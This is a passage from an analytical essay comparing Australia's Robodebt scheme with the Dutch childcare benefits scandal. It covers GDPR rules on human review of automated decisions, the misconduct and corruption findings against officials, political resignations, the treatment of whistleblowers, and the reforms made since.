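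In Australia, the right standard of evidence would have protected people even without a reviewer. If DHS had required evidence of fortnightly earnings from the start, the OCI could not have raised a debt just because someone did not reply.

But the right standard alone would not have protected the parents in CAF 11, where officials skipped steps that the law already required. An official who expects parents to forge documents can meet all five conditions and still refuse an honest parent, so a working check also needs a reviewer who is willing to believe the evidence. That is difficult to guarantee, but it would have helped if someone other than the first decision-maker and their close colleagues had handled the objections.

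A human reviewer would have stopped many of the wrong decisions only if DHS and Benefits had also made other changes. An Australian officer with the pre-2015 powers and instructions would have prevented a large share of the false debts, but the officers DHS employed from 2015 onwards had neither. Dutch caseworkers were checking files throughout, and Benefits still made wrong decisions.

### What the law counts as human involvement

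Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

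The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in a judgment of 7 December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA produced scores that predicted whether people would repay, and banks decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it made no decisions. The rule can therefore apply even when an employee formally takes the final step, depending on how much the score influences the outcome.

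Robodebt was never subject to the GDPR, but it is a useful test of the rule. A debt that the OCI raised against someone who had not replied would clearly have been an automated decision. The manual programme of 2015 is less clear. An officer did the calculation, but someone who may only divide a given total by the number of fortnights has no real influence on the result. The two telephone calls required after 2017 would probably not have been enough human involvement either, because the officer had to reach the person, not reconsider the figure.

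Much of the Dutch scandal falls outside the rule because a right to human involvement does not help parents whom human officials have treated unfairly, as in CAF 11. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the risk-classification model's score might itself have counted as a decision if caseworkers nearly always refused the applications the model selected.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since tried to make meaningful human intervention easier to put into practice. Its guidance, published for consultation in March 2025, covers the reviewers, the design of the technology, the working process and how the organisation supervises it all. The authority notes that lack of time or an unclear screen can affect the result. The guidance covers most of the first three conditions in the table. It does less to address the legal standard, since an organisation could design an excellent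 review procedure around a mistaken reading of the law.

Australian law, by contrast, expressly allows automated decisions under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, so the absence of an officer did not by itself make a Robodebt debt unlawful. The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automation in government services but did not recommend that an official approve every decision. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, by its own count, some of them only in principle. A year later the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on what the framework should contain.

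The path to review that the Commission recommended would be the main human check in such a framework, and Robodebt suggests that few people would use it. In response to Glenn's report, DHS wrote to 114,653 people with debts from before 26 May 2017 to say they could ask for a review. Manthorpe records that 4,857 of them made contact and 707, about 0.6 per cent of those DHS wrote to, asked for a review. DHS sent the letters by ordinary post or email, so some may never have arrived. It also did not explain in them why it had charged the recovery fee or that personal circumstances might be a reason to remove it. More people might have asked for a review if DHS had told them that their debt could be based on an average, and that averages were often wrong.

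## Who was held responsible, and what happened to staff who objected

The four views also lead to different conclusions about blame. If Australian officers warned their superiors, who carried on anyway, most of the blame belongs to the superiors. If DHS designed the process to exclude officers, it belongs to the designers and the ministers who approved the design. Dutch caseworkers who no longer questioned the result would share the blame with their managers, but if they only applied the law, much of the blame could fall on parliament and the courts.

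Australian investigators examined the conduct of individual officials and found fault mainly with senior ones, but no minister lost office over Robodebt. In the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned, but no authority appears to have publicly found a named official guilty of misconduct.

### The Australian misconduct findings

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the Code of Conduct for federal public servants, published the results of its inquiries into 16 people. Its reviewers found that 12 of them had breached the code, 97 times in all. The breaches included carelessness, lack of integrity and misleading others.

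The commission named only two of the 12, both former heads of DHS. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. The reviewers found that Campbell failed to ensure the department sought legal advice on the scheme and created a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems. The finding about culture supports what Jeannie-Marie Blake and the anonymous Centrelink employees said about DHS, though it does not confirm any particular threat. It fits Colleen Taylor's experience less well, since she wrote to Campbell directly and senior officials met her.

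Ten unnamed people committed the other 72 breaches. They were probably not compliance officers, because the Australian Public Service Commission describes everyone it investigated as highly experienced, with an impeccable professional reputation. Agency heads could refer any current or former employee to the inquiry, including frontline staff. The reviewers said that some senior officials had delegated an unsustainable amount of work to junior staff and then deflected responsibility for it.

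Only the four people who still worked in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. Campbell was not among them. In July 2023 she was an adviser at the Department of Defence on a salary of A$900,000, and SBS reported that the department suspended her without pay three days after the Royal Commission's report came out. She resigned later that month, so she could no longer be demoted by the time of the findings.

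Even the findings against the former department heads were in doubt for a time, because several of them argued that the law did not clearly allow the commission to investigate them. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, the government had to amend the Public Service Act urgently, and the amendment, which also validated the reviews already under way, became law on 26 August 2024. The most senior people therefore faced the weakest formal penalties, although losing a well-paid post and a reputation is a real consequence.

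### The two corruption findings

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body decided in June 2024 not to investigate them, but reversed that decision after an independent reconsideration and began work in April 2025. Its Commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, so a deputy led the investigation, which involved questioning more than 40 witnesses.

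In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by Scott Morrison, Campbell, DHS's former chief counsel Annette Musolino or the DSS official Catherine Halbert. Neither finding of corrupt conduct involves a bribe or personal gain. Under the legislation, conduct can be corrupt if it could stop a public official from doing their job honestly or impartially, and misleading an official can have that effect.

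Withnell was the general manager at DHS responsible for the branches that developed the scheme. He intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet's expenditure committee. The proposal did not mention averaging or DSS's advice that the scheme's use of it was unlawful. The Royal Commission described Withnell as a central figure in choosing the proposal's wording.

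Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office in 2017. The Royal Commission's sealed findings, which the anti-corruption report quotes, describe how this happened. At a meeting on 16 January 2017, Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. The office later received a document that combined that advice with the more favourable advice of 2017, along with an explanation that made three false claims:

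1. DHS had adjusted its plans for averaging after DSS raised concerns in 2015.
2. Because of this adjustment, DSS no longer thought that the scheme needed new legislation.
3. The 2014 advice was about a different proposal from the one DHS had carried out.

DSS's 2014 instructions to its lawyers would have exposed the third claim, because they described the proposal the lawyers were advising on. The Royal Commission found that DSS deliberately withheld the instructions and that Wilson was involved in the decision.

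Both findings show that Withnell and Wilson gave DSS and the Ombudsman false information about Robodebt, so they did not have to overrule either of them. DSS officials had objected to averaging before the scheme began, and the Ombudsman might have objected in 2017. The deception of the Ombudsman also harmed frontline staff, because managers could cite the resulting April 2017 report to any officer who still had doubts.

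The Royal Commission made the same finding, in the same words, about Halbert and Wilson: each had knowingly acted in a way that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman, had that effect, or both. After its own investigation, the anti-corruption body found that, of the two, only Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Why the findings did not lead to prosecutions

An anti-corruption finding requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The investigator must be "reasonably satisfied" on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the conduct more likely than not took place. More serious allegations need stronger evidence, under an approach that dates back to *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), but not the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires.

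The two bodies can also use different evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission relied on key admissions and statements that witnesses made during its investigation, which a prosecutor could not have used in a criminal trial. The Commission can compel people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but the law limits the use of those answers against them.

The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to the public prosecutor because it concluded that the admissible evidence was insufficient to prove their alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. If an official admits in a compulsory interview to deliberately leaving a document out of a file, an investigator can make a finding based on that admission. A prosecutor would have to prove the same intention from emails and colleagues' memories, and an email with a missing attachment does not show whether the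 sender was dishonest or careless.

The sealed chapter remained secret for nearly two and a half years. It also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body and the heads of departments, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, and all of these have finished. None is known to have led to a prosecution.

After the corruption findings, the Australian Greens complained in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* that no minister had been held accountable. No minister has received a formal penalty, but "scot-free" is an exaggeration for officials who now have findings of corruption or misconduct against them, and the Greens compete with both of the parties that have governed since 2015. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission says that ministers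 of the former government bear "ultimate responsibility". Voters had removed that government in May 2022, before the Royal Commission began, so those ministers no longer held posts from which they could resign.

### Dutch resignations and the decision not to prosecute

In the Netherlands, the consequences were mainly political. Menno Snel resigned as state secretary in December 2019, during a parliamentary debate on the scandal. On 15 January 2021, about four weeks after the first inquiry reported, Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. Eric Wiebes, by then minister of Economic Affairs, left immediately, while the others stayed on as caretakers. Lodewijk Asscher, no longer a minister, had resigned as Labour Party leader the day before. Rutte's party won the election that March, and he led the next cabinet too.

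Several of these politicians had told the inquiry that they did not know, or did not fully understand, what was happening to parents. This could not save the cabinet, because Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do whether or not they knew about it. The claim is also more believable from some of them than from others. Snel's is strong, since PwC found no sign that anyone had given him Sandra Palmen's memo. Wiebes's is weaker, because in 2014 he had asked in the margin of a memorandum why parents had to repay everything. Asscher had read that many in his ministry thought full repayment very harsh, although nobody had proposed to him that the rule should change.

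What an official knew matters much more in criminal law. In May 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported its own tax service to the public prosecutors over possible discrimination and *knevelarij*, the offence an official commits by demanding money for the State that the official knows is not owed. In January 2021 the prosecutors announced they would not open a criminal investigation.

The requirement to prove knowledge would have made caseworkers very difficult to prosecute. Until October 2019 the courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach, so an official who applied it had good reason to think the debt was legally due. The senior officials who expected about 20 per cent of a suspect organisation's clients to be innocent are harder to excuse. But a prosecutor would probably have had to prove they knew that a particular parent owed nothing, not just that some of the clients had done nothing wrong.

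Neither parliamentary inquiry examined the conduct of individual caseworkers. After the second inquiry reported, members of parliament asked whether officials had deliberately used nationality to distinguish between people, and why. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the committee replied that it had not investigated the officials' intentions and could not say. That limit was reasonable for an inquiry into laws and institutions, but it means nobody has publicly identified which Benefits employees acted out of prejudice and which followed instructions or objected to them.

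| Rank | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | No formal penalty; no corrupt conduct by Morrison | Snel resigned in 2019 and the cabinet in 2021 |
| Heads of departments | 25 code breaches by Campbell and Leon, without a sanction | No known public finding of individual misconduct |
| Other senior officials | Serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson; 72 code breaches by ten unnamed people, four of whom received sanctions | No known public finding of individual misconduct |
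| Frontline staff | No known finding of misconduct | No known public finding of individual misconduct |

Withnell and Wilson may be among the ten unnamed people, so the Australian totals cannot simply be added together.

The Australian results fit both the view that staff warned and were overruled and the view that DHS's managers designed a process that left officers out. They don't independently confirm either view, because the investigators drew heavily on the Royal Commission's evidence, which covered senior officials much better than junior ones. The Dutch results hardly test the four views, because the cabinet, by resigning, accepted responsibility for everything its officials did without settling whether they were obedient, prejudiced or ignored.

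### How the objectors fared

Blake says her treatment got worse after Robodebt ended, when she gave evidence about it. She is suing the Commonwealth in the Federal Court, and Neilson has described her allegations. She says a team leader told her in about mid-2016 to comply, transfer or leave. When she later told a director she intended to speak to the Royal Commission, he allegedly warned that this "could cost you your job if you're not telling the truth".

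Blake testified in January 2023. She says that managers then had more of her work checked than usual, and that when she asked why, her team leader said only that he had been told to do it. After an online shop started selling a mug with her face and a line from her evidence on it, the team leader allegedly asked her not to bring it to the office because it might offend others. Blake stopped working at Services Australia in May 2023 and applied for incapacity payments. She says that while she was away, she had to take a call about the Commission's final report, and that a superior told her on the call that anyone who had breached the Code of Conduct could face a warning, suspension or dismissal.

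She wants damages for hurt, stress, humiliation and lost wages. The Commonwealth denies receiving any concerns from her about the scheme's lawfulness. The case was still before the court in late July 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed.

The denial matters more for Blake's allegations about 2016 than for those about 2023. To show that managers punished her for objecting in 2016, she probably has to show that they knew what she was objecting to, which is hard to prove because few people write down a conversation with a team leader. Her evidence to the Royal Commission was public, so the Commonwealth can hardly say that it was unaware of it, and the dispute about the events of 2023 is more likely to be over motive. The extra checks and the reminder about the code could be reprisals or ordinary management at an agency that expected a damning report.

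Taylor remained in her job until she retired, and later received a national honour. One of the anonymous Centrelink employees reported being bullied and then dismissed after making an internal disclosure. In the Netherlands, Pierre Niessen received an apology only after KPMG confirmed most of his reports in 2021, about five years after he had left the office in Oss. The recognition Taylor and Niessen received came too late to help the people whose debts were at issue.

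In 2017, Benefits rejected Palmen's advice to compensate the CAF 11 parents. She became state secretary on 13 December 2024, according to a letter to parliament from the finance minister, Heinen (2024). Her official duties, published in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2024), include compensating all of those parents, running the benefits system, replacing it and following up the second inquiry's recommendations. She lost the post when her party left the cabinet in 2025, but returned on 5 September of that year, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025). In October 2026 she was still in office but no longer belonged to any party.

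Warnings still did not reliably reach senior levels after Palmen's appointment. In September 2025, an internal memo at Benefits warned that affected parents were not receiving all the relevant documents. The ministry later said that the memo had "never reached" Palmen, as de Kruif reported in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. Officials had earlier failed to pass on Palmen's own memo in much the same way.

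Information about the rediscovered data vault did reach Palmen, but parliament had to wait about nine months to hear of it. She told NPO Radio 1 that this should have happened faster and that she should have asked about it more often. Members of parliament were also losing patience with the pace of compensation. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer eist concrete actie voor sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that one urged her to come up with concrete steps at last.

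### Reforms to consultation and feedback in Australia

Many of the reforms since Robodebt are meant to help staff speak up or managers listen. They would be useful where managers do not know about a problem. A compliance officer in 2016 was in a different position, because Taylor and others had already reported the problem.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's most directly relevant recommendations were to consult frontline staff on new programs (13.1), improve feedback processes (13.2) and have senior executives spend time in frontline service (23.6).

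The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists all three as implemented by November 2024. At about the same time, the minister Bill Shorten said in the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* that Services Australia was consulting frontline staff on new programs. A third of its senior executives had taken part in a frontline program that began in May 2024. Government News' *Services Australia aims to restore trust* reports that the agency has since published a four-year strategy, in which it promises to embed consultation and make better use of staff feedback.

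These statements show that the procedures exist, but not whether staff now feel safe using them. Official progress counts also depend on what "implemented" means. Shorten said that Services Australia had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to it, all except the one on data-matching governance. The government-wide list from November 2024 marks at least 14 of the same 26 as "ongoing". Some of these may be permanent commitments, but the two counts can't share one definition of "implemented". A later audit, reported in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that the data-matching recommendations were still not fully in place. The agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

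Of the three measures, consultation during design would have had the best chance of helping. If DHS had sincerely asked compliance officers about averaging in early 2015, the officers could have explained why they used it only as a last resort. At that stage, managers could have changed the plan without admitting to thousands of false debts. By 2016, the savings were in the budget and the reviews were under way.

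Better feedback procedures would have helped less. Under recommendation 13.2, managers should "review and respond to staff feedback", and DHS arguably did this with Taylor's 2017 email, since officials looked into her complaint and met her. But the averaging continued, because nobody had to decide whether she was right or explain in writing why the practice should continue. Giving executives time in frontline service has a similar limit. An executive who sat with a compliance officer in 2016 might have understood the problem better, but would still have had to tell a minister that the promised savings were unrealistic.

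Reviewers at the Australian Public Service Commission found that even very experienced officials were unable or unwilling to have difficult conversations with ministers and other departments. They also found that when officials did raise concerns and receive assurances, too few checked whether anything had changed. Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, because "culture is set from the top down". The government quoted this passage in its 2023 response.

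### Whistleblower protection and the Ombudsman's powers

In 2016, Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 already protected public servants who reported wrongdoing internally and, in limited circumstances, those who went outside the government. It did not protect someone who merely disagreed with a policy. Taylor's complaint that officers had to ignore evidence would probably have qualified as a report of maladministration, but a manager could more easily have dismissed a general objection to averaging as a policy disagreement.

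The government promised reform in two stages. The first took effect on 1 July 2023 and strengthened protection against reprisals. By July 2026, the second had either not happened or not gone far enough for Blake's lawyers. Kieran Pender of the Human Rights Law Centre was still calling for stronger protections that month, including for people who give evidence to royal commissions. Neilson quotes him as saying the harm could have been prevented if the government had listened to Blake and many of her colleagues from the start.

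Stronger protection might have spared an officer in 2016 some of the treatment that Blake and others describe, and more staff might have come forward, but it would not have made anyone act on what they said. In January 2017, a whistleblower's account reached a journalist, the public and the minister, and the government called it incorrect.

A change to the Ombudsman's powers would probably have done more, although it has little to do with frontline staff. The Royal Commission recommended that department heads and public servants have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist an Ombudsman's investigation, and that the Ombudsman have the same direct access to departments' records as the Auditor-General. The government introduced a bill on 10 October 2024, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. By March 2026 the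 National Anti-Corruption Commission had reported that the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman and on budget proposals were in force. It made no recommendations of its own because it thought these measures should be enough to prevent similar corruption.

A duty to assist might not have deterred Wilson, who was prepared to mislead the Ombudsman. Giving the Ombudsman access to the files is a better safeguard because it does not rely on an official's honesty. If the Ombudsman's staff had been able to search DSS's records in early 2017, they could have found the 2014 advice and the instructions behind it. They might then have reported in April that the scheme was probably unlawful, more than two years before the Solicitor-General's advice. This would have been too late for the officers who objected in 2016, but most of the people Robodebt targeted received their letters after April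 2017.

### The Dutch reforms

The second Dutch inquiry put more emphasis on officials' understanding of their role. In its answers to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the committee said that officials must make sure the government keeps to its own rules, and that their employers should treat this as a core skill in recruitment, personnel policy and leadership. It also wanted more diverse teams with a better sense of how people live, and a reform of general administrative law to put people at the centre of government action.

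It is hard to say how much of this the government has carried out by late 2026. Parliament can check more easily whether a law has been amended than whether thousands of officials have become more aware of their role. When the committee made its recommendations, it had looked only broadly at what was already under way. Palmen is formally responsible for following them up, and the memo that failed to reach her in 2025 suggests that at least one of the old problems remains.

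The recommendation on officials' role could have helped in Oss, where only Niessen refused to close objections without deciding them. He might have had allies in an office that hired and promoted people for insisting on the law. The recommendation would have been less help to a caseworker who disliked the all-or-nothing approach, because before October 2019 the courts read the law as requiring officials to reclaim the full allowance.

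The committee also cited an earlier parliamentary inquiry into implementing organisations, which had described how warnings weaken as they move up an organisation. Frontline staff might give a measure they considered unworkable a red or orange flag, but the flag would turn greener at each higher level. If staff said a measure could work under certain conditions, the conditions often disappeared and only the "yes" remained. Consulting frontline staff would not correct this unless the minister or parliament could also see their original answer.

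The changes to Dutch whistleblower law are more definite. An independent authority, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders (House for Whistleblowers), opened in July 2016, the year Niessen left the Oss office. Since February 2023, the Whistleblower Protection Act has allowed employees to report to an outside authority without first reporting internally. An employer who treats a whistleblower badly must now prove that the report was not the reason.

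An outside authority would have helped Niessen. He could point to a clear breach of the law that affected many people and that his superiors at every level had failed to correct. KPMG later confirmed most of his reports just by checking them, so an outside investigator could probably have done the same years earlier. A caseworker who reported the all-or-nothing approach in 2016 would have had a much harder time, because Benefits could have cited a Council of State ruling in response.
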